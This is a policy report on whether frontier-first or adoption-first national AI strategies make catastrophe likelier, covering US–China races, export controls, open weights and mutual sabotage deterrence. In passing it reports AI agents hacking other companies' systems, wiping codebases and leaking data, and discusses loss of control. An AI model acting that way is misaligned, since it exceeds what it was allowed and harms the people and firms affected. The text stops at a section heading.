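# Catastrophic risk under frontier-first and adoption-first national AI strategies

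## The two strategies and the catastrophes they are said to risk

Governments that want to gain from artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide where to direct money, electricity and diplomatic effort first. Under a frontier-first strategy, a government gives priority to developing the most capable AI systems before rivals do. Under an adoption-first strategy, it cares more about the wide use of AI, at home and abroad, than about having the most capable system. The frontier is the most capable AI at a given time, which in 2026 means models from a few American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

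Most of the debate concerns the United States and China, and most of it is about growth and power. Whether either strategy makes a catastrophe more likely is a separate question. Some people answer it with a restraint-first position, which rejects both the race to develop frontier AI and the race to adopt it. They think slowing or jointly limiting frontier development matters more than winning either race.

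### What a government does under each

Frontier-first policy works mainly on supply. The government subsidises research and data centres, speeds up permits for construction and power plants, and tries to keep rivals from getting the same inputs, mainly through export controls on chips. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April 2026 that rules issued in October 2022 and October 2023 restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools that make them. Frontier-first policy also relies on secrecy to protect what export controls cannot. Officials now treat the security of AI companies as a national concern. In late 2026, the FBI charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing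 the U.S.–China AI Race* calls this kind of competition an arms race and contrasts it with a platform race, in which the winner is the one whose systems other people build on.

Adoption-first policy tries to increase demand for AI. Governments buy AI for their own ministries, train workers, open test sites where firms can try the technology cheaply, and help foreign customers pay for it. Georgetown Law's *Diffuse and Democratize* urges the US government to treat development finance and adoption by allies as central instruments, arguing that markets alone will not spread AI to poorer countries, where capital is expensive. This spread of AI to more users, firms and countries is called diffusion.

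Open-weight models are also part of the adoption-first strategy. Anyone can download, run and alter such a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Alibaba's Qwen is an example, and Chan notes that Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on it. The developer of a closed model rents out access and can end it, whereas anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model keeps the copy.

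Policy instruments do not always fit neatly into one strategy. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, cited the need "to win the AI race" in May 2025 to justify selling advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. He was defending export promotion, an adoption-first policy, in frontier-first terms. The strategies differ in what a government chooses when they conflict. For example, a chip sold abroad cannot be used to train a model at home, and a developer that publishes its best model also gives it to its rivals.

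### Five races, not one

No large country does only one of these things. The most useful map of the mix comes from Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, and Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND, who set it out in Foreign Affairs in July 2025. In their own summary, Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, distinguish five races between the United States and China and say what the US government should do in each:

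- **Innovation.** The aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as a hypothetical AI that could outthink the smartest humans. The government should secure computing power, energy and talent for the companies, enforce export controls and guard against espionage.
- **National security.** Armed forces and intelligence agencies have to turn AI into an advantage, which requires early access to new models and faster procurement.
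- **The economy.** Tax credits and grants would push AI and robots into factories, logistics and energy, with retraining for workers who lose their jobs.
- **The global AI stack.** The stack is the chips, data centres, models, applications and standards that countries buy or adopt together. Here the tools are public finance and access to American cloud computing for emerging markets.
- **The race to the bottom.** Both sides should want to avoid this one, in which competition tempts them to cut corners on safety. Kahl and Mitre recommend crisis simulations and narrow cooperation with China, starting with the exchange of information about AI incidents.

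A frontier-first government prioritizes the first race, and an adoption-first government prioritizes the third and fourth. Either can claim to be pursuing the second, since an army needs good models and has to use them.

RAND returned to the scheme in July 2026 with *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, in which Jackson (2026) treats the five races as a single event and asks what happens if AI accidents become common. He borrows Jeffrey Ding's image of a marathon of adoption that starts where the sprint to advanced AI ends, and argues that countries should compete on net benefit, meaning the benefit that remains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. In some of his scenarios, the country that lost the sprint comes out ahead because it handles that harm better. The scenarios are hypothetical, and Jackson assumes large benefits throughout and varies only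 the harm. They still show a connection that a list of five separate races can hide, which is that a country loses the fifth race through the way it runs the other four.

### The American mix in 2026

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who are to ensure that the United States keeps its lead. Its head, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, gave the reason: "The risk of not being first is high" (quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar*, 2026). "Super intelligence" here is the government's new term for artificial intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" but left the legal meaning unchanged. In the research debate, superintelligence still means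 a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in every field.

Companies do nearly all of the building. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, while private AI investment in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024. American strategy therefore consists largely of clearing the way for companies and holding back foreign competitors. The official response to safety concerns has also relied on companies. Technology executives signed a voluntary accord with the White House in late September. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have an independent committee meet by 31 January 2027.

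US strategy also has an adoption strand. Kahl and Mitre quote Sacks: "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning." US policy on China has both eased and tightened. In January 2026 the Commerce Department said it would review licences for certain advanced chip exports to China case by case, and in October a federal order required civilian agencies to remove products of the Chinese developer DeepSeek from their systems. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports both measures in *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). Critics think the adoption strand is too weak. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, argues that the United States is missing the diffusion race in Africa, where developers choose models by affordability and access.

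### The Chinese mix in 2026

Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that raises output across many sectors, rather than AGI. He described China as running several races at once.

One is efficiency. Chinese developers favour designs that activate only part of a model for each word or word-fragment it processes, and they compress models to run on fewer or weaker chips. They also use distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has attributed large distillation campaigns to several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek. Chan accepts that the campaigns are serious but says they do not fully explain China's progress, because distillation improves a model only up to a point and Chinese researchers publish real innovations.

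Another of Chan's races is adoption. The national AI Plus programme aims to put AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government services, and Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reports more than 30 national pilot bases where firms can test applications. For markets abroad, Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, sees a preference for systems that are cheap, open-weight and easy to export. Chan's third race is physical integration, meaning robots, vehicles and devices. The robot maker Unitree said it built over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

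China is also interested in the frontier. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI, and Chan likens the state's drive for self-sufficiency in chips to the Manhattan Project. He attributes China's present mix of the two strategies partly to scarcity. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. A country that cannot buy enough chips will look adoption-first whatever its leaders prefer, so China's mix might change if chips became plentiful.

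Estimates of the gap vary. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, from November 2026, puts the American lead at six to nine months and the advantage in computing capacity at about seven to one. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months and roughly sixteen to one. In April, The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* put the lead at only two or three months. About six months is a fair working figure for the lag in models, but the ratio of computing power is much less certain.

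### Which country actually adopts faster

*Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares three surveys that differ even on which country is ahead, though commentators often say that America invents AI while China deploys it. The surveys are by the software company SAS with Coleman Parkes Research, the consultancy McKinsey, and Microsoft.

| Survey | Measure | China | United States |
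|---|---|---|---|
| SAS, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organisations using AI (Greater China and North America) | 56% | 57% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Respondents who regularly use AI for work (same regions) | 25% | 15% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

Part of the disagreement comes from what is counted. A firm counts as a user whether one department has a chatbot or the whole production line depends on AI. The United States clearly leads in the share of people who use AI, but the same Microsoft percentages imply about 150 million users in China and 58 million in the United States. China also had more factory robots in operation in 2024, with 2,027,200 compared with 393,700 in the United States. According to CSIS, some American adoption runs on Chinese open-weight models, which further complicates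 the comparison.

Official Chinese figures are also hard to reconcile. Xinhua, citing the state planning agency, reports that AI has penetrated more than 80 percent of key industries. An industry ministry official put adoption among larger manufacturers at just over 30 percent, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). The two agencies may be counting different things, but neither figure comes with a definition that would show whether they are.

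A Foreign Affairs essay of November 2026, which Minval Politika's *Скрытое преимущество США в сфере ИИ* summarises in Russian, goes further and argues that the United States has the decisive lead in adoption, because AI spreads through cloud services and business software, which American firms use far more. Small Chinese hospitals that tried DeepSeek lacked the information systems to collect and process the data it needed. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, makes the related complaint that observers often mistake Chinese policy targets for achievements. On this evidence, "adoption-first" reasonably describes Chinese priorities but is a poor guide to results outside robotics.

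### What counts as a catastrophe

In this report, a catastrophe means mass death, the collapse of systems on which a whole country depends, or a permanent loss of human control over AI, with human extinction as the extreme case. Jackson lists cases in which AI agents have already wiped company codebases and leaked sensitive data, but he judges that even future incidents costing billions of dollars would fall well below a national or global catastrophe. A faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world in 2024 and cost about $13 billion, and that was not a catastrophe in this sense either.

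Two routes to such an outcome dominate the debate. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, as when a terrorist group uses a model to help design a pathogen. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. A limited early example came in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their own AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). Kahl and Mitre add unintended military escalation, which can follow from either misuse or loss of control.

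Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help: trained refusals, filters, monitoring, and limits on who has access. If a customer of a closed model keeps asking how to make a virus spread more easily, the model should refuse and the company can close the account.

Takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research to far beyond it, partly determines how much any of this depends on national strategy. If takeoff lasts a few months, a country with a six-month lead might finish before its rival begins, but the same lead would hardly matter if takeoff lasted twenty years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American officials came to expect a fast takeoff and a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning lasting dominance for whoever reached AGI first.

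### The two charges

Critics of frontier-first strategy say that racing reduces caution and cooperation. Pre-deployment testing, in which developers check a model for dangerous capabilities and behaviour before releasing it or using it widely in-house, takes time, and a race leaves less time for it. Sacks said of the lead over China that "every month counts". Race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between nations with a finish line and a winner, also makes it harder to share safety information with the rival country. A larger lead may not relieve this pressure. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough to slow down, none had a clear answer. Clayton takes the opposite view, that coming second would itself add to the danger, above all from adversaries.

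Critics of adoption-first strategy argue that a government which promotes AI everywhere spreads dangerous capabilities along with useful ones. More users means more people who might misuse a model, and a developer cannot withdraw a model once its weights are open. A Foreign Policy article, summarised in Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, warns that China's way of spreading AI has no off switch. Clayton has similarly said that open models can serve "nefarious" purposes once released. Defenders can prepare during the adaptation buffer, the time between a dangerous capability first appearing at the frontier and its becoming widely available. As a current example, 80,000 Hours describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos as the first model to raise serious national security concerns, and expects a Chinese equivalent within months, from an industry in which most companies release their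 best models openly. Both strategies contribute to that outcome, since American developers created the capability at the frontier and Chinese developers may make it downloadable.

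## The argument that a frontier lead makes catastrophe less likely

Many supporters of a frontier-first strategy accept that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and they want the United States to lead partly for that reason. The best-known version of their argument is Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail*, part of a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made a more hesitant version, mostly in defence of export controls on chips. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, repeats parts of it for the Trump administration. Put together, the case runs as follows:

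1. A country that is months or years ahead can spend some of that time on safety.
2. If it does not lead, a less careful rival will set the terms.
3. Defenders need the most capable AI to protect themselves from other people's AI.
4. Developers can guard a closed frontier model in ways that are impossible once they release it.
5. Rivals negotiate seriously only with a country that is ahead.

Someone could accept any one of these and reject the rest, and the evidence for them is uneven.

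### Spending a lead on safety

If a developer's models are improving very fast and its staff can no longer tell whether the newest one is trustworthy, a two-year lead would let them pause for six months. They could also move much of their computing power to alignment research, which is work on making AI systems do what their developers intend. Aschenbrenner calls this "cashing in" part of the lead. If the lead is only two months, he expects fear of China to push the United States to continue with no margin for safety. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei similarly imagined a two-year lead, of which six months might be used to make American systems safe. Some formal models of races also predict that developers will be more cautious when the lead is larger.

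Amodei prefers to get the lead through export controls rather than by developing AI faster. A country that accelerates uses up the time it hoped to gain, whereas chip controls slow the rival without speeding up development at home. He added that the plan might be futile.

So far the lead has been much too small for a safety delay. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei judged that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older. Estimates from 2026 put the lead at about two to nine months, so a six-month delay would use up most or all of it. Amodei's answer is to enlarge the lead. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* (2026) reports that he wants democracies to keep it "as large as possible".

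Someone also has to decide to use the lead to slow down. A company that pauses alone loses ground first to its American competitors. Amodei points out that one law could bind all of them, and he thinks a lead would make such a law practical because it would counter the objection that China would jump ahead. But the United States has so far relied on a voluntary accord. In September 2026, after Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Trump dismissed calls for government to slow AI. He described them as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). This is consistent with Qian's finding that nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough.

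Defenders can reply that a lead only gives its holder the option to be cautious. Amodei himself has described chip controls as one of several measures that keep options open, and has said that such measures are not enough. The reply is fair, but it makes the claim much weaker, because a lead then reduces risk only to the extent that its holders would use it for safety. The US government showed little sign in 2026 that it would.

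### A less careful rival

In Aschenbrenner's worst case, China steals an AI system that can do AI research by itself, takes fewer precautions than the United States, and gets first through the "intelligence explosion", the period in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. Amodei argues that if China can get millions of chips, both countries will have very powerful AI, and China may turn more of it to military use. If it can't, he expects the United States and its allies to be alone at the frontier for a time, and they might make the advantage last by using AI to improve AI. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," Bessent said in September, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* (2026).

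Much of this fear is about domination. Aschenbrenner argues that robot soldiers and police who obey one leader would prevent the kinds of coups and revolts that brought down earlier dictatorships. Such domination would be terrible, but it differs from mass death or AI escaping human control. The argument applies to those risks only if Chinese developers are more reckless than American ones, which Aschenbrenner raises as a possibility but does not show.

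Aschenbrenner makes the military case for a lead by comparing superintelligence with the technology gap of the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had 292 deaths and Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive, and that better sensors and swarms of tiny drones could even let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear forces. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that an attacker could not rehearse such a strike under real conditions, and that the defender could add decoys, vary its routines and keep its systems off networks. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that comes second would keep its deterrent, so there is less reason to accept a high risk of accident in order to come first. Bauschard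 (2026), in *The Race to What?*, makes the more basic objection that Amodei does not say which capabilities the lead must cover, how large it must be or how long it must last.

Observers disagree about whether China is racing to AGI. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) states that leading companies in both the United States and China are. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers care more about a technology that raises output across the economy. Chip purchases offer a partial test. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence. Bessent said on 20 November that Chinese orders were few because China was building its own chip industry, in which it was "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A government trying to reach AGI in the next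 two years would probably buy every good chip available, so the few orders look more like preparation for a long contest.

Aschenbrenner's answer is that the Chinese leadership had not yet grasped the importance of AGI when he was writing in 2024. He compared China to Google, which looked far behind OpenAI in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later. On this reading, the American lead protects against a Chinese sprint toward AGI that may come later. That is easier to defend than the claim that China is already sprinting, but it gives the United States less reason to hurry now.

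### The strongest model as a defence

In the same November interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. The Straits Times does not report him explaining how the lead would provide that defence.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model exposed serious flaws in widely used software. The US Treasury worked with the eleven largest American banks to repair theirs and planned to move on to regional and community banks, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later described a programme called Project Gold Eagle as a clearinghouse for what federal agencies learn about resilience (Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*,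 2026). This episode suggests that a country that has such a model first can use its lead to find and repair its own weak points. If a Chinese laboratory had built the model first and not disclosed the flaws, American banks might have learned of them from an attack.

But Mythos was also a source of danger, because officials worried that criminals or terrorists would exploit the American model itself. The frontier developer was therefore supplying both the threat and the warning. Flaws are also harder to repair in some systems than in others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that a frequently updated program such as the Chrome browser can stay fairly secure, while power and water systems may run unrepaired software for years because they cannot be shut down or because the supplier has gone out of business. The attacker's advantage is greater in biology,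 since a new pathogen can spread long before anyone has a cure. Bessent's claim is therefore fairly strong for banks, weaker for water systems and weakest for pandemics. Even banks benefit from the lead only after somebody uses the better model to find the flaws and somebody else fixes them.

### Whether a lead survives theft and imitation

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can monitor customers and cut them off. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to protect the weights of the most advanced models as they protect other dangerous secrets, and they warn that open-weight models make terrorism easier. Amodei is less concerned about openness itself. He told ChinaTalk that he would not want a very powerful model to reach China by theft or by release, but that the theft or release of a weak model doesn't matter much.

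Keeping a model closed protects it only if the company that holds it is secure. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that Chinese intelligence could easily infiltrate American laboratories, and that an insider could pass on the key algorithmic ideas in a one-hour call. A thief who took the weights of an automated AI researcher would not need to train one. Aschenbrenner therefore called for much tighter security. Until that security exists, every American breakthrough may also speed up AI development in China, and perhaps North Korea, which is a problem for the frontier-first case he supports.

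Imitation is harder to stop than theft because it works through ordinary access to a model. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies, including the FBI, said that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from Claude, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They said the Chinese government might have known, according to The Straits Times. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation, KPBS reports. Chan's caution applies here too, since distillation improves a model only up to a point. NDTV reports that chips are also smuggled through Southeast Asia and that Chinese firms rent American chips in data centres there. It concludes that China has continuously narrowed the gap despite export controls.

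Amodei argues that the controls can work because smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but not a hundred billion, and the most powerful AI will need millions of chips. He accepts that China will probably catch up in chips over ten to fifteen years, but he expects the critical period to come by 2030 at the latest, so the controls only have to hold until then. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, likewise calls hardware the American advantage "for the next several years" in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. The record so far partly supports them. The United States has perhaps seven to sixteen times as much computing power as China, yet its models are only about six months ahead, so chips seem fairly easy to guard but the capabilities developed with them seem much harder to protect.

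The administration is also inconsistent about closed models. In September Bessent told a House committee that the government should encourage more open models, partly to stop the large laboratories from capturing their regulators. *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026) presents this as a way to counter Chinese developers. But anyone can download an open-weight model, so rivals would not need to steal it. Supporters could reconcile the two positions by keeping open models well below the frontier, as Amodei's view roughly implies.

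### Negotiating from strength

Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty between evenly matched rivals "fanciful" because a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, so either side could gain a great deal by cheating. By contrast, the nuclear arms cuts that American and Soviet negotiators agreed to in the 1980s left thousands of warheads on each side, so a country that cheated by building a few more would have gained little. He therefore wants the United States to offer a deal only once it is clearly going to win. China would accept limits on the spread of dangerous AI in return for a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits. His model is the bargain under which countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power.

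Bessent thinks something like this has begun. During the Beijing summit in May, he said that China was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that the two countries would not be having such discussions if China led (AsiaOne). The two governments kept talking, and in November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI.

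Near-equality and shared alarm would explain the talks about as well as his explanation, American strength. The gap was narrowing while the talks went on, Mythos had just alarmed governments, and China could threaten to withhold rare earths that American weapons makers need. The November agreement also did not restrict the contest itself, as Bessent stressed. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will never sign a deal on the pace of AI that puts it permanently in second place. Salib still wants the United States to apply pressure by threatening to throttle trade, but to get limits that bind both sides. Aschenbrenner could reply that a country certain to lose will accept whatever terms it can get, but that assumes the country has no other way to respond.

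### Sabotage as a response to a lead

*Superintelligence Strategy* is largely about the risk that a rival would respond to a superintelligence project by attacking it. Hendrycks and colleagues share many frontier-first aims, including domestic chip factories, AI-enabled weapons and strict chip controls, and they dismiss a voluntary moratorium as unenforceable. But they reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because they expect a rival to attack it before it finishes. The rival would fear that the United States might lose control of the AI, endangering everyone, or keep control and have the rival at its mercy.

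"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state trying to stop a rival's project would start with espionage and then try covert sabotage, such as blackmailing insiders to tamper with training data or hacking chips so that they fail more often. It would then move to open cyberattacks on cooling and power, and finally to missiles. Hiding a data centre underground would not help much, because the paper estimates that it could take three to five times as long to build, and insiders could still sabotage it. If each side knows all this, neither should bid for dominance. To keep the standoff stable, the paper proposes that governments spell out the steps of escalation, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary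 chatbot service.

Aschenbrenner thinks a two-year lead is safe and a two-month lead is dangerous, but under MAIM a rival would feel it had to prevent a two-year lead. He does expect strong incentives for first strikes, and he wants to offer China a deal partly to head off a last-ditch attack. The weakness of his plan is that he would make the offer once an American victory is obvious, which is also when China has most to gain from sabotage.

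MAIM works only if states notice a dangerous project in time and agree on what makes it dangerous. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, and they may be wrong. He adds that a victim cannot credibly threaten to punish a covert attacker it cannot identify. Sarah Kreps concludes in the same volume that the long, uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed leads developers to cut corners.

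Kreps's proposal and MAIM both depend on rivals being able to see what the leader is doing. Aschenbrenner's version of the lead depends on secrecy to keep China from copying an American project, but that secrecy also keeps China from checking that the project is not a bid for dominance.

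## The argument that putting adoption first is safer

Secrecy, sabotage and hurried testing are easier to justify if whoever builds the most capable AI first gains a permanent advantage. Supporters of an adoption-first strategy mostly deny that being first has this effect. They usually write about economic power rather than catastrophe, so the safety argument combines claims from several of them.

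### A marathon instead of a sprint

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, made the best-known version of the economic case in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025). Ding expects a "diffusion marathon", in which countries spread AI through their economies over decades. He thinks the United States is preparing for the wrong race, because American security officials picture a sprint to AGI that will be over in a few years. He said in an interview for the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026) that the marathon has "no obvious finish line".

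Ding argues from history that general-purpose technologies, such as AI, make a country richer only after ordinary firms have learned to use them. Electricity raised American productivity four decades after the first dynamo, because other inventions, such as the steam turbine, had to come first. He adds that the Soviet Union led in electrical innovation, yet by 1970 the United States had spread the technology most widely. He would therefore judge a country by whether breakthroughs at its best universities and laboratories reach small firms in Iowa or Qinghai. Georgetown Law also concludes from his work that no great power has kept a general-purpose technology to itself. Britain tried and failed to stop skilled steam engineers from emigrating during the Industrial Revolution.

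All this concerns growth, and Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that his argument had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. His claim that adoption decides national power could be true even if a terrorist used an AI model to kill millions of people, so the safety claims need separate support.

### How wide use might reduce risk

The most direct safety argument is that developers have no reason to rush in a long competition that nobody is about to win. A developer could spend three more months on testing and lose only some sales. *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, a Stimson Center paper (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026), adds that most industries can make large gains with models that are close to the frontier. A government that believed this would have little reason to waive safety rules for a small lead. By contrast, *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel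 and Tokson, 2026) points out that President Trump cancelled basic safety reporting requirements soon after taking office, and that his later plan for "Winning the Race" called for removing barriers to innovation.

But countries can also race to adopt. In 2023, Schneider and Mittelsteadt's *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* proposed a diffusion-centred strategy and warned that the West might fall behind if it regulated AI more heavily than China did. It opposed licences for AI but supported public spending on AI safety, partly to prevent a backlash. An adoption-first government may therefore feel less pressure to hurry its laboratories but more pressure to relax the rules on how people use AI.

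Another claim is that ordinary use exposes faults that testing misses. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, gives the example of a sepsis-prediction tool from the health-software company Epic. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer during testing but did not help predict sepsis before a doctor had noticed it.

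Self-driving cars show how customers and regulators can act on such experience. Waymo introduced its cars cautiously and became the market leader, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor think the companies' safety records partly caused these results. They contrast cars with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the products cause and companies have had less reason to improve.

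Learning from use works best when failures are frequent, visible and small enough to survive. There might be no second chance after an engineered pandemic, and years of good behaviour in an office would not prove that an AI system would stay obedient once it had a real chance to escape control. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception by AI is an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix. They also argue that organisations will not give a system important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. This reasonably describes how a careful hospital buys software, but it assumes that organisations under competitive pressure will be as careful.

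Slow adoption would also give institutions time to learn. After the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new limits such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption of AI to leave time for similar corrections. As evidence that adoption is slow, they cite an August 2024 survey that found 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours.

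Klaassen and McDonald go further and argue that democracies cannot adopt AI widely without first making it safer, because a distrustful public will resist. They report that 72 percent of people in China trust AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States and other Western democracies. To close the gap, they want independent evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its failures before real users do. China, their own example of success, weakens this argument. They say it adopted AI quickly under a political system with much weaker protections for privacy and civil liberties, and that students at its elite universities rank misaligned AI last among existential risks. Trust evidently helps adoption, but people can trust AI that has not been tested well.

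The remaining claim is that a country whose AI other countries depend on can set conditions for its use. Georgetown Law proposes that the US International Development Finance Corporation, which had about $43.4 billion in combined exposure by fiscal year 2025, pay for data centres and cloud services abroad on terms that protect transparency, privacy and auditability. Lenders could add safety requirements to such terms, but not very demanding ones as long as borrowers could get a Chinese system without them.

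### Normal accidents and net benefit

Jackson starts from the opposite expectation, that wide use will cause accidents however careful people are. He takes this from Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*, which identifies two properties that make a system dangerous. One is interactive complexity, where separate failures can combine in ways the system's designers never imagined. For example, two faulty parts might together start a fire and silence the fire alarm. The other is tight coupling, where processes run fast and operators cannot easily stop them or isolate a broken part. A university is complex, but it has enough slack to keep most failures small. A system with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident, and an extra safety device may only add new ways for its parts to interact.

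AI agents, which operate without asking a person each time, add to both properties. They act quickly and unpredictably inside networks that are already complex. An agent that manages supplies might order a part thousands of times instead of once, and the error could disrupt suppliers before anyone noticed.

Jackson's case for competing on net benefit follows from this, since repeated accidents would eat into the gains from AI year after year. He compares AI incidents to fires and describes four possible worlds:

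1. **Significant net benefit.** Incidents are mostly small and local, and the gains far exceed the damage.
2. **Small net benefit.** Incidents are larger or more frequent, some spread beyond the firm or country that caused them, and the damage uses up most of the gains.
3. **Small net cost.** AI "wildfires" spread through industries and across borders, and the damage slightly exceeds the gains.
4. **Significant net cost.** In an AI "firestorm", countries suffer one incident after another, many of them caused by others. The damage is nearly catastrophic.

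He then imagines a country that gets advanced AI later than the winner of the sprint but has 5 percent lower costs from incidents. An example with invented numbers shows how it could overtake the winner. Suppose AI brings a country 100 units of benefit a year once adopted. Country A adopts it immediately. Country B waits three years, but its better preparation keeps its yearly costs 5 percent below A's.

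| Invented case | A's yearly cost and net result | B's yearly cost and net result | When B's total passes A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap accidents (world 1) | 20, leaving +80 | 19, leaving +81 | After 243 years |
| Expensive accidents (world 2) | 90, leaving +10 | 85.5, leaving +14.5 | During year 10 |
| Accidents cost more than AI brings in (world 3) | 102, leaving −2 | 96.9, leaving +3.1 | From the start |

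In the middle row, A still leads by 90 to 87 after nine years, but B leads by 101.5 to 100 after ten. The top row shows that the same 5 percent advantage makes almost no difference when accidents do little damage. Resilience is therefore most valuable in the scenarios where AI is most dangerous.

Like Jackson's own illustration, the model keeps costs constant, and it gives A no way to turn its early gains into faster growth. It also assumes that B suffers no harm before it adopts AI, although Jackson says elsewhere that incidents in his worse worlds would hit countries that had stayed out of the sprint. Its most important simplification is to treat harm as something a country can recover from. Jackson deliberately sets aside human extinction and similar outcomes, which can't sensibly be subtracted from a country's gains.

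Some of his proposals still bear on catastrophe because they could stop a small incident from growing into a large one. He wants limits on how fast agents can act, manual backups for power and communications, and ways to shut down one customer's AI in a data centre without cutting off the rest. He also argues that the ability to manage AI risk is a major source of national advantage, which gives competitive governments a selfish reason to fund these measures. He finds that neither American nor Chinese strategy currently treats it that way.

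Jackson has reservations about putting adoption first. He notes that Ding's strategy covers what a country needs to spread AI but not how to compete amid the risks that success would create. Preparation for those risks is also lagging. In a 2026 Deloitte survey he cites, only one in five companies already using AI said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

### Resilience instead of restriction

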